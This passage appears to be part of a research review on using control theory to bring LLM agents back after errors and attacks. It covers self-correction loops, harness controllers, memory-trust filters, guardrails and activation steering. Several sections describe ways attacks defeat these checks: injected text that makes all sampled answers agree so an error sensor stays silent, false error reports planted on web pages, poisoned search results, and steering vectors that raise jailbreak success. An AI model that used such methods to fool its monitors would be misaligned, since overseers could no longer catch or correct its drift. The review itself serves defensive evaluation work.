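Under-correction and moderate over-correction both shrink the error. Above a gain of 2, each revision would make it larger.

The measured gains varied with the size and direction of the error. Qwen3 32B over-corrected when it had to delete words and under-corrected when it had to add them. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a dead zone, a range of inputs that produces no response. Its median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. If a program repeatedly reported that a draft was 10 words short, the draft would therefore tend to stay 10 words short.

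Post-training can change these curves a great deal. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to many requests to delete words, and it changed the length in the right direction only 31% of the time, compared with 90% for the instruction-tuned version. The tuned version of Qwen3 8B made the error worse 14% of the time, compared with 47% for the untuned version, but it left the length unchanged 50% of the time, compared with 36%.

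The error signal seems to have reached the untuned Llama but to have had little influence on what it wrote. A simple classifier, given the model's internal state just before it wrote a revision, was 90% accurate at telling whether the draft was too long or too short. On a related set of drafts, however, the model edited in the right direction only 25% of the time. The classifier's accuracy is less surprising than it sounds, because the feedback stated the direction in words.

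The curves fit new texts well, but they are less useful for predicting what happens in a loop. Gemma 2 9B followed the ideal line fairly closely in both directions but succeeded on only 29.6% of exact-length tasks. A median can be right even if most single edits miss the exact word count.

Jiang and colleagues also used the curves to predict edits in separate runs of up to eight revisions. Using each model's own curve reduced the average prediction error by 11% compared with using one curve for all the models. However, for six of the nine models, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve. For the tuned Llama, even the shared curve was more accurate than its own. The gain therefore seems to depend on what has already happened in the run, which a single-step measurement doesn't capture.

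### Drafts that repeat

Most failed runs returned to a draft that the program had already rejected, word for word. Jiang and colleagues counted a run as stuck if its last three drafts were identical, and as a cycle if it ended by going twice through the same sequence of two to four drafts:

| Kind of task | Failed runs | Repeated some earlier draft | Ended stuck | Ended in a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
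| Exact length | 5,272 | 84.8% | 55.4% | 13.6% |
| Lexical | 4,805 | 78.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |
| Compositional | 2,093 | 90.2% | 71.2% | 8.2% |

A stuck run has reached a bad fixed point, which a gain of zero would produce. A gain of exactly 2 would produce a cycle, in which a draft that is 10 words too long becomes 10 words too short and then 10 too long again. Cycles in the lexical tasks may have another cause. For example, moving one word into its required position may push another out.

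Among runs that had not succeeded by the fourth revision, those in which every draft was a repeat were much less likely to succeed later. Their odds of success were about 5% of the odds for runs without repeats, after adjusting for the current error and other differences. This doesn't show that repetition caused the failures, because harder tasks may cause both. When the researchers continued 144 selected failures for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of context.

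One possible cause is the record of earlier drafts and complaints, which the model reads before each revision and may imitate. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the full history and once with only the task, the current draft and its list of violations. On exact-length tasks, the results were as follows:

| Model | Runs | Gain in new drafts at the next step | Success with full history | Success without it |
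|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 42.2 points | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 120 | 49.2 points | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Removing the history usually got the models to start making edits again, and more of those edits went in the right direction. But about four in five Llama runs and more than nine in ten GLM runs still failed.

On the other kinds of task, removing the history did not even reliably help agents escape from repetition. Across nine combinations of model and task, it changed the escape rate by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the combinations and rose by more in the ninth, which had only 11 runs.

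Part of the harm arises when a model's first revision is identical to its first draft, because deleting the history then recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. The model repeated itself in 199 of 209 such cases. Excluding these cases turned one of the largest losses, 31.7 points for Qwen3 14B, into a gain of 13.0 points.

Deleting the conversation worked far better for Shnaidman's chat models than it did here. Those models then answered the question from scratch, whereas here the faulty draft stayed in the context and the model still had to repair it. An agent with a drifted portfolio or a half-edited file also has to make repairs, because deleting the conversation leaves the portfolio or file unchanged.

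### Models that have to find their own errors

After an attack, there may be no program that can supply the right answer, so the agent may have to find its own error. An early paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. Correction did work when reliable outside feedback was available.

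These findings no longer hold as a general rule. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats them as results about particular models, prompts and tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to review their own answers without outside information. Averaged over the models, the review improved results on every benchmark, but by very different amounts.

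It helped most when answers were easy to check. In one task, the model had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

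Haiku also over-corrected in Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick the right words. When asked to reconsider, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A model that almost always revises is responding to the request to reconsider, whether or not it has found an error.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, give a rule for when another round of review is worthwhile:

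rate of correcting wrong answers / rate of spoiling right ones > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

A model with 90% accuracy has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so revising its answers raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. This condition holds exactly when accuracy is below the resting level in Yang and colleagues' equation.

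Models also seem to have particular trouble correcting errors in text presented as their own output. *Self-Correction Bench* planted identical errors in users' messages and in models' outputs. On average, 14 models without special reasoning training failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own outputs, although they could identify the same errors in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%.

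*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models flagged a false claim more readily when it appeared to come from someone else. The study used only 30 cases per setting, and in all of them the model had failed to find the error in its own work, so the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Still, when an agent inherits a drifted record, it would be easy to test whether presenting the record as another agent's work helps it notice the errors.

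Outside feedback still helps models fix considerably more errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors when it was only asked to improve the answer, and 95.6% when it also received feedback about the error. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, feedback raised the share from 42.7% to 77.9%.

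### CyberCorrect

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built a self-correction loop with explicit control parts. The sensor has the model answer a question five times and measures how much the answers disagree. It also asks how confident the model is in each step and whether each step follows from the one before. It combines the results into a single error score:

s = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × (1 − lowest confidence) + 0.25 if any step fails the check

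In one example, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price, and the model adds the two discounts to get 35%. Two of the five answers disagree with the majority, the confidence in the faulty step is 35%, and that step fails the check. The score is therefore 0.16 + 0.23 + 0.25 = 0.64, above the 0.3 threshold for a correction.

The controller then chooses a prompt for the type of error. For an arithmetic error, the prompt is to recompute a particular step; for a gap in the logic, to supply the missing reasoning; and for a doubtful assumption, to re-examine the facts. In the example, the prompt includes the correction that the second discount applies to the reduced price, and the model then outputs the correct 32%.

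The loop stops after three rounds, or earlier if the score changes by less than 0.05. If the answer flips back to an earlier one, the loop returns the version with the lowest score. If a correction raises the score by more than 0.1, the loop reverts to the previous version.

Wu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4, a very old model, on 440 reasoning tasks that they had built for the purpose:

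| Method | Accuracy | Overshoot | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – | 1.0 |
| "Please reconsider" | 61.2% | 22.7% | Not reported |
| Chain-of-Verification, the best rival | 73.6% | 13.9% | 6.2 |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 8.2% | 14.7 |
| CyberCorrect without its error detector | 72.4% | 19.3% | Not reported |
| CyberCorrect without rollback | 77.1% | 15.6% | Not reported |

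A lighter version with 7.3 calls still reached 77.9%, so the extra model calls don't explain the whole advantage. On two public benchmarks, the full system beat the same rival by 3.2 points. The detector mattered more than the rollback, so most of the improvement came from a better error signal.

Overshoot here means that the error score rose by more than 0.1 at some point. This score comes from the same detector that steers the loop, so a correction that spoils a right answer without raising the score doesn't count as overshoot. The stopping rule has a similar weakness. It ends the loop when the score stops changing, even if the score is still high, so stopping doesn't show that the agent has recovered.

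Wu and colleagues' rollback compares the latest score with the previous one and undoes a correction that seems to have made things worse. This is useful, but their comparison to windup protection doesn't fit, because the loop has no error sum that could wind up. They are open about this kind of borrowing, calling control theory a "design vocabulary" and offering no proof of stability.

A rollback also needs a judge that can tell which version is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed a planted error with feedback but not without it, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time. A harness that relied on such a judge would sometimes discard the correction.

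### Agents that recover unprompted

An agent that uses tools gets some outside signals without asking, because a wrong click changes what is on the screen. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,403 errors that agents made in ordinary computer and web tasks. Without help, the agents corrected 54.8% of the errors in the computer tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

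The corrections took a median of two steps in computer tasks and three in web tasks, not counting the errors that agents never corrected. The slowest took 78 steps. When agents visibly recognised an error, they usually did so within about a step, but the time they took to fix it varied more. They completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they corrected every error, but in 18.0% of runs where they corrected only some, which is no better than the 20.6% for runs where they corrected none.

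Duan and colleagues suggest waiting when an agent seems likely to recover and intervening when it doesn't. Their predictor, which uses up to five recent steps, identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents would not correct, depending on the model. They did not test any interventions, so we don't know whether an early correction would have interrupted a recovery or sped it up.

### What this means after an attack

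All of these studies test ordinary errors, with no adversary trying to keep the models wrong, so the results show what a corrective prompt can do under fairly favourable conditions.

An attack can disable the error signal. If an injected instruction pushes all five of an agent's answers the same way, CyberCorrect's sensor detects no disagreement. If the lowest confidence is 90% and no step fails, the score is 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035, far below the threshold, so the loop doesn't correct the wrong answer. Cai and colleagues point out that more sampling can reduce random error but not an error that all the samples share. Waiting for the agent to notice its error is also riskier after an attack than after a wrong click, because a purchase that serves the attacker's goal looks like any other successful purchase.

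The error report should therefore come from a check outside the attacked context, and it should probably include the size of the error. "You hold 50% of the fund in green shares and should hold 10%" gives a model more to act on than the goal reminders that only slowed drift in long conversations. In *Feedback Friction*, replacing a bare "wrong" with an explanation raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on AIME by 26.7 points. But extra detail can also hurt. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025), hints about the location of an error made every tested model do worse.

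An agent may correct too little even when it is told its exact error. Several agents in the trading game named the right goal but kept the wrong shares, which looks like a dead zone. An evaluator could test for this by starting the agent with portfolios that are 5, 10, 20 or 50 percentage points off, telling it the exact error each time and measuring how much it sells. The evaluator should repeat the test with the attacker's text still in the context. Unlike a draft of the wrong length, that text keeps pushing the agent off course, so a proportional correction would leave a steady-state error.

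If the agent responds to an error report by repeating the same action, sending the report again will probably help little. Deleting the history is worth trying, especially if it contains the attack, but the harness should then check whether the agent has returned to its baseline, not just whether it has done something different.

Responding strongly to error reports is also risky, because an attacker can write false ones. For example, an attacker could put up a web page claiming that a trading agent's portfolio is 40 points short of its green target. An agent that corrects itself quickly and fully would then do the most damage, unless it can distinguish the harness's reports from everyone else's.

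## Can a controller outside the model bring the agent back?

An agent reads the harness's error reports and the attacker's text in the same context, so it can mistake one for the other. The most practical reason to put the controller in separate software, the harness, is that doing so removes part of this problem. The harness can store the setpoint and the sum of past errors as ordinary variables, which no text in the model's context can overwrite.

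An outside controller is rarely fully separate from the model, because it still needs a sensor to observe the agent. Agents act mostly through language, so the sensor is often another language model, and an attacker who fools that sensor can mislead the controller without access to its variables. The controller's correction is often text too, and the agent may not follow it.

With a separate controller, it is also easy to measure the controller's recovery instead of the agent's. The controller's internal variable may return to normal simply because its formula requires it, while the agent still misbehaves.

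### Gubernaut

Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, built a controller to keep agents calm when users provoke them. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rates each user message for its intensity and for how hostile or friendly it is. The controller receives these ratings and a measure of repetition, but never the text. It then updates a number called arousal, which can't fall below zero:

arousal(t+1) = arousal(t) + g·h(t) − d

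Here h is the intensity of the message multiplied by its hostility, and is zero for a friendly message. The gain g and the decay d are constants that Sharma keeps secret. With g = 0.2 and d = 0.07, for example, four messages with h = 0.72 would raise arousal from 0 to 0.30, and five friendly messages would bring it back to 0.

While arousal is high, the controller instructs the agent to respond to the evidence and not to mirror hostility. It also makes the agent's word choice less random if the model allows it. After an attack, it tells the agent that the tension is over.

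Sharma tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 with and without the controller. The same four models rated how reactive each reply was on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5. On 17 single messages, most of them provocations, the controller lowered the average score by 1.48 for Gemini, 0.61 for Claude, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose replies were already calm without it.

In two longer conversations, the user attacked the agent in turns 4 to 7 and apologised in turns 8 to 10. Over the last three turns, arousal fell from 0.293 to 0.142 with GPT-5.5 and from 0.345 to 0.207 with Gemini. Sharma found the same pattern with all four models and considers it the clearest evidence that the loop works.

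This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the formula lowers arousal whenever the user's messages stop being hostile, whatever the agent does. The controller mainly measures the disturbance rather than the agent's deviation, which engineers call feedforward control, so it would not detect an agent that stayed defensive after an apology. An early version had this problem. Its arousal value returned to normal, but the agent's behaviour did not. Sharma then added the message saying that the tension is over.

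In the final version, the judges' median score was at most 2 in every turn after the apology, so the agents also behaved calmly. This doesn't show that the controller kept them calm, because GPT-5.5 averaged 1.26 without it and 1.12 with it over all the long conversations. Sharma has also not yet compared the controller with a fixed instruction to stay calm, which might have much of the same effect.

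Another weakness, which Sharma acknowledges, is that the sensor measures tone rather than intent, so a politely worded malicious request could leave arousal at zero.

### Adjustable inertia

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave an agent a mood with adjustable inertia. A word-based program rates the sentiment s of the latest exchange. The controller uses this rating to update the mood a and its speed v, then describes the mood in the agent's prompt:

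v(t+1) = μ·v(t) + (1 − μ)·(s(t) − a(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + v(t+1)

If the inertia μ is 0, the mood matches the latest sentiment. A higher μ makes the mood change direction more slowly. Suppose the mood is −1 and at rest when the conversation becomes neutral (s = 0). With μ = 0.8, the mood passes zero in turn 4, overshoots to 0.48 and doesn't stay within 0.05 of zero until turn 23. With μ = 0.95, the swings shrink by only about 2.5% per turn.

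The test was a 25-turn conversation with a 7-billion-parameter model. The user became adversarial in turn 6 and conciliatory in turn 14. Subaharan counted the mood as recovered once it rose above zero after its lowest point. The mood recovered in all five runs with μ = 0 and all five with μ = 0.8, but in none of the five with μ = 0.95.

An agent without a stored mood was also scored as recovering in none of its five runs, but its sentiment stayed near zero throughout, so it had little to recover from. The controller therefore seems to have created much of the deviation it later recovered from. The result shows that too much inertia can keep a controller in its attack state long after the attack, but it isn't evidence that the agent's conduct recovered, because the recovery score applies only to the controller's variable. In the numerical example, the mood would also count as recovered by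 that score in turn 4, although it was still swinging 18 turns later.

### PID control of a dialogue

A PID controller combines proportional and integral corrections with a derivative one, which depends on how fast the error is changing. In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) used one in a simulated sales conversation. One language model played a financial company's chatbot, which tried to persuade a visitor, played by another model, to contact an adviser. The controlled variable was the visitor's resistance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

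In their worked example, the target is 0.15 and the visitor's resistance is barely falling:

| Turn | Resistance | Error (target − resistance) | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.52 | −0.37 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.35 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 0.49 | −0.34 | −1.46 |

The gains are 1.0 for the present error, 0.2 for the sum and 0.5 for the change, so the correction in turn 4 is

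u = 1.0 × (−0.34) + 0.2 × (−1.46) + 0.5 × 0.01 = −0.340 − 0.292 + 0.005 = −0.627

The proportional and integral parts are nearly equal. If resistance stayed at 0.49 for another turn, the proportional part would stay at −0.34 but the integral part would grow to −0.36, so the controller would push harder the longer the conversation was stuck.

However, this correction limits the resistance score that the simulated visitor may report next, on a scale from 1 to 5, and does not change what the chatbot writes. In the example, the score may move by up to 2 × 0.627 = 1.254 points. As printed, the rule for a stalled conversation lets the score stay the same or rise, but not fall, even though the controller is meant to lower it.

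The full system persuaded 78.1% of visitors, compared with 46.1% for a chatbot with only a system prompt. A visitor counted as persuaded only if they chose to contact an adviser and their final resistance was below 0.40, so the controller was limiting a number that helped to determine its own success. A real visitor wouldn't have a resistance score that software could limit. The system also included a learned rule for choosing the chatbot's sales approach, and Liss and colleagues did not test the PID controller alone. The study included no attack to recover from, so it mainly illustrates the arithmetic.

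*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) applies PID control to a more relevant problem, auditing a model's reasoning. A judge model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, mainly on whether the steps support the conclusion, without knowing the right answer. The error is how far the score falls below a target of 0.8, plus a penalty when several models start to agree without shared evidence. The controller uses this error to adjust how strongly the auditor challenges the reasoning.

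They gave older models 500 school mathematics problems, first without a hint, then with a user's confident but wrong hint, and finally with an audit of the answers given after the hint:

| Model | Correct without hint | Correct with wrong hint | Correct after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
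| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4% | 83.6% | 89.4% |

With outside criticism, Llama returned to its baseline and GPT-4o regained 3.2 of the 5.6 points it had lost. This is direct evidence that such criticism can undo much of an attack's effect on behaviour. But runs took no more than two rounds on average, so the integral and derivative terms could contribute little. The comparison was with unaudited answers, so a fixed request to check the reasoning might have worked just as well.

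The auditor can also miss errors. In 51 cases on causal reasoning questions, no form of criticism corrected the models because they supported wrong conclusions with coherent reasoning. An attacker who plants a false premise could produce the same kind of error. The measured effect of criticism also depends on the judge. Criticism seemed to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a net gain of 30 correct answers when GPT-4o was the judge, but a net loss of 11 when the stronger GPT-5.2 was.

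### Deciding when to rewrite the prompt

A harness can also correct an agent by permanently rewriting its instructions. The danger is that one false error report may lead to a lasting mistake. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, compared three rules for when to ask a language model to rewrite the prompt:

- The proportional rule requests a rewrite after any large enough error.
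- The integral rule keeps a sum of errors in which older errors count for less, and requests a rewrite when the sum reaches a threshold.
- The derivative rule tries a new prompt for a while and restores the old one if errors increase.

The integral rule resets its sum after each attempted rewrite, which prevents windup. Suppose the sum keeps 80% of its value at each step and the threshold is 2. One false report raises the sum to 1, and it then fades. Three in a row raise it to 1, 1.8 and then 2.44, which triggers a rewrite.

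Xu tested the rules on simple tasks lasting 120 steps, with 10% of the feedback false at random. In one, Qwen3-14B had to label numbers by colour, and the correct labelling rule reversed three times. Accuracy was 47.8% without rewriting and 68.5% with a rewrite every 15 steps. The proportional rule reached 90.2% with about 20 calls to the rewriting model, and the integral rule reached 89.7% with 10. In a number-guessing task, the integral rule had an average error of 4.4 with 39 calls, while TextGrad, an existing prompt optimiser, had an average error of 5.2 with 105 calls.

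These scores measure the agent's behaviour, and they show that waiting for evidence to accumulate avoids many rewrites and lowers accuracy only slightly. However, an attacker doesn't send false reports at random. In the numerical example, three false reports in a row would be enough to change the prompt, and the change would remain after the attacker left.

### Letting only validated outputs into memory

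Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*, control what an agent remembers. Their system keeps a validated memory separate from incoming text. At each turn, GPT-5.3, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 each propose an answer, and the controller computes

trust = α·support + β·agreement − γ·drift

Support measures how well the validated memory backs the answer's claims. Agreement measures how closely the answer matches the other two, and drift measures how much adding the answer would change the memory. Only the most trusted answer may enter the memory. If its drift exceeds a threshold, the controller quarantines suspicious pieces and may roll the memory back.

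The test ran for 500 turns, 172 of which contained attacks such as poisoned search results and instructions meant to take effect later:

| System | Turns with a successful attack |
|---|---|
| One model | 17.8% |
| Majority vote of three models | 9.6% |
| Prompt filter | 7.4% |
| Controller without drift measure | 4.5% |
| Controller without rollback | 1.6% |
| Full controller | 0.0% |

The percentages are shares of all 500 turns. If every successful attack came in an attacked turn, 17.8% would mean that about half the attacks on the single model worked. Choosing what to store seems to prevent most of the damage, since attack success fell to 1.6% even without rollback.

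Two turns triggered recovery, and the controller prevented their effects from persisting. Jamshidi and colleagues report a drift of 27.63 for these turns, but they define drift as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 1. The number must therefore measure something else. Their definition of a successful attack also depends partly on the controller's checks, so an attack that those checks missed might not have counted. A more convincing test would compare the attacked agent's task results with those of an identical agent that wasn't attacked.

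### Replacing risky actions

Most guardrails block actions that look dangerous. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing to act can itself be dangerous, as when a car is heading for an obstacle. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, predicts how close the agent will come to failure after a proposed action, assuming the agent then does its best to stay safe. If the predicted margin is below zero, ReGuard substitutes a safer action.

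One test of ReGuard involves an online shopping cart with a $50 budget and a limited number of removals before checkout. Suppose the cart holds items worth $30, $25, $20, $15 and $5, and the agent can remove two. Removing the $5 item first would bring the total closer to the budget, from $95 to $90, but the best second removal would still leave $60, so ReGuard should intervene immediately. If it removes the $30 item instead, the agent can remove the $25 item next and finish at $40.

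Pandya and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to make these predictions and choose replacements. When it steered a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A version of the guardrail LlamaGuard that stopped the car when it predicted danger had the fewest failures, but the car reached the goal no more often than it did with the unprotected agents. In the shopping test, the trained model stayed within budget from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without extra training.

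These results measure outcomes in the environment, which is better evidence than a controller's internal variable. But ReGuard can change outcomes without changing the actions the agent proposes. If malicious text stays in the context, the agent may keep proposing the same bad action, and the harm could return as soon as someone switches ReGuard off. An evaluator could check whether ReGuard's interventions fall back to their usual rate after the attack.

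ReGuard also guards against only the failures its designers specified. A budget limit wouldn't stop a diverted agent from buying the wrong item at an acceptable price. Since ReGuard reads a text description of the web page, a false price on the page could mislead it as well as the agent.

### Which studies measured the agent's recovery?

| Study | Controller's variable | Behaviour measured | What it was compared with |
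|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | Arousal | Calmness of replies | The same attack without the controller |
| Subaharan | Mood | None in the recovery score | Other inertia settings |
| Liss and colleagues | Visitor's resistance | Choice to contact an adviser | A chatbot without the controller |
| Chang and Geng | Reasoning score | Correct answers | The same model with and without the hint |
| Xu | Recent reported errors | Task accuracy or error | Other rewriting rules |
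| Jamshidi and colleagues | Trust and drift | Harmful outputs accepted | Other defences |
| Pandya and colleagues | Predicted safety | Collisions, safe arrivals and spending | Other agents and guardrails |

Only Chang and Geng measured how far behaviour returned towards a baseline without the attack. The wrong hint was apparently still in the context, so their test shows correction while the hint could still influence the agent, not what happens after the attack is gone. Sharma followed agents for three turns after the user became friendly, but did not compare them with a matching conversation that had never turned hostile.

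### Delay, false alarms and lost context

A controller outside the model takes time to run. Jamshidi and colleagues' system took about 31 to 33 seconds per turn, and roughly twice as long per token as a single model. Gubernaut needs an extra call to a small model before each reply, but Sharma did not measure the delay. Late corrections also make a feedback loop easier to destabilise. In the one-variable model with a carry-over of 0.6, basing each correction on the previous turn's error lowers the upper limit for a stable gain from 1.6 to 1.

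False alarms can do more harm than the attack. On Chang and Geng's causal questions, criticism made models abandon 21 to 32% of their correct answers, and GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Liu and Meng's rule implies that the same rates of spoiling and correcting answers would reduce accuracy more for an agent that is usually right. It therefore seems wise to save strong criticism for runs with some other sign of an attack.

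Control can also interfere with an agent that was already doing well. In the sales simulation, the system reduced the share of grieving visitors who had contact with an adviser from 90.1% to 65.6%. ReGuard's monitor mostly made the opposite error, passing 99% of safe actions but catching only 56% of unsafe ones. When ReGuard advised a simulated driver, it intervened in 62 to 72% of steps, depending on the driver's personality, though such a poor driver may have needed that much help. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator that reliably reports the consequences of actions, and many kinds of agent don't have one.

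Protecting memory can remove useful information as well as malicious text. Jamshidi and colleagues' controller rolls back to the checkpoint with the lowest total of estimated risk plus a penalty for each step back. If the risks are 0.9 now, 0.4 one step back and 0.3 two steps back, and the penalty is 0.2 per step, the totals are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, so the controller goes back one step. But each step adds the same penalty, whether it discards nothing of value or the user's main request.

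The support score also puts new facts at a disadvantage, because a claim scores zero if nothing in memory supports it. When a customer gives a new address, the controller may favour an answer that still uses the old one.

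## Can feedback on the model's activations bring it back?

A harness corrects an agent through its text, its memory or its actions. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can also change its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes and generates text. Several such methods greatly reduce harmful replies. But almost all the tests apply the correction from the start, so they show that it can prevent a deviation but don't show whether it can end one.

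### Activations and steering vectors

A language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer updates the list, partly with information from earlier tokens. These lists are the model's activations. The weights stay fixed, but the activations depend on the text, including any adversarial text.

Researchers find a steering vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of texts, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for polite replies and (1, 2) for hostile ones. The steering vector towards politeness would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to the average hostile activation gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the polite average. Another method, directional ablation, removes the part of an activation that lies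 along the vector.

### Steering as proportional control

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues show that these methods are forms of proportional control. They treat each layer as a time step. If h(k) is the activation entering layer k and u(k) is the correction, then

h(k+1) = f(h(k) + u(k))

where f is whatever the layer computes. The setpoint is the average activation for the wanted behaviour, and the error e(k) is that average minus the average for the unwanted behaviour. This error is the steering vector. Adding a multiple of it means setting u(k) = K·e(k), which is the definition of a proportional controller.

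As in the one-variable model, such a controller leaves a steady-state error if a disturbance persists. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose PID Steering, which adds an integral term (the sum of the errors at earlier layers) and a derivative term (the change in error since the previous layer), the latter meant to reduce overshoot. They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B and on an untrained model with 150 layers. With proportional steering alone, the error plateaued. Adding the integral term removed the plateau but caused overshoot, which the derivative term then reduced.

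PID Steering improved only modestly on proportional steering. On Gemma 2 2B, the best proportional method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.7%, and PID Steering cut it to 0.5%. On Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 5.8% to 1.2% and 0.7%, respectively. Proportional steering therefore achieved most of the reduction. When steering was used to make models comply with harmful requests, PID Steering raised the success rate on five models by 1.6 to 5.8 percentage points over ordinary steering. The method works equally well for steering models toward or away from harmful behavior, so it is also useful to an attacker who has the weights.

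### Layers, tokens and turns

PID Steering sums the error over the layers of a single pass through the model, not over the turns of a conversation, so an agent that has been off course for 20 turns gets the same correction as one that just went off course. In PID control over turns, the correction grows while a dialogue is stuck.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the error in advance, as an average over training prompts, and use this feedback to design the steering vectors. When the model is in use, PID Steering runs open-loop, adding the vectors without checking whether the current conversation has gone wrong.

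An older method did measure the error in each new input. *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Attackers replaced words with near-synonyms to cause wrong answers. For each layer, the researchers found the region of activation space that ordinary training texts occupy, and a controller moved each new activation back towards it. Accuracy under attack improved by nearly 10% on average for standard models and about 5% for models already trained to resist attacks. With OPT-1.3B, a small and now very old language model, accuracy under one attack rose from 16.6% to 44.7%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 91.2% to 88.7%. The experiments used only the proportional and derivative terms of PID control and left out the integral term.

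In their error analysis, Chen and colleagues split the disturbance into a part that points out of the ordinary region and a part that stays inside it. The controller shrinks only the first part. If the two parts have sizes 3 and 4, the total error is 5 before correction and still 4 after a perfect one. A strange substitute word may push the activations out of the ordinary region. But a user who confidently insists on a false claim is writing ordinary text, so much of that disturbance may stay inside the region, where the controller can't detect it.

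Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, measure the error while the model writes. Their controller compares each token's activation with a setpoint and keeps a running average of recent errors. The larger the current error and the average, the more likely it is to steer that token. In their linear model, the steady-state error is

N / (1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ))

where φ is the carry-over from one token to the next, g is the effect of steering one token, κₚ and κᵢ are the proportional and integral gains, and N depends on how far the unsteered text is from the setpoint. With φ = 0.6, g = 0.5 and κₚ = 0.4, raising κᵢ from 0 to 0.4 shrinks the error by a quarter. It can't remove the error, because a running average forgets old errors and so stops growing when the error is constant.

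Steering only some of the tokens also damaged the text less. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 23.0 without steering, 41.2 when Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token, and 23.9 when their controller steered about half. But the running average starts from zero for each generated text, so this controller keeps no information from earlier turns either.

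### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a chat model's activations that shows whether the model is still behaving as a helpful assistant. They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies, and they averaged the activations over the replies in which it had taken on the role. The axis is the average activation of the model's default replies minus the average over all fully played roles.

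Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the tested models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it, even though nobody was trying to attack them.

A model's position on the axis is only a rough guide to its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues asked a harmful question after a role-playing turn, the position in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

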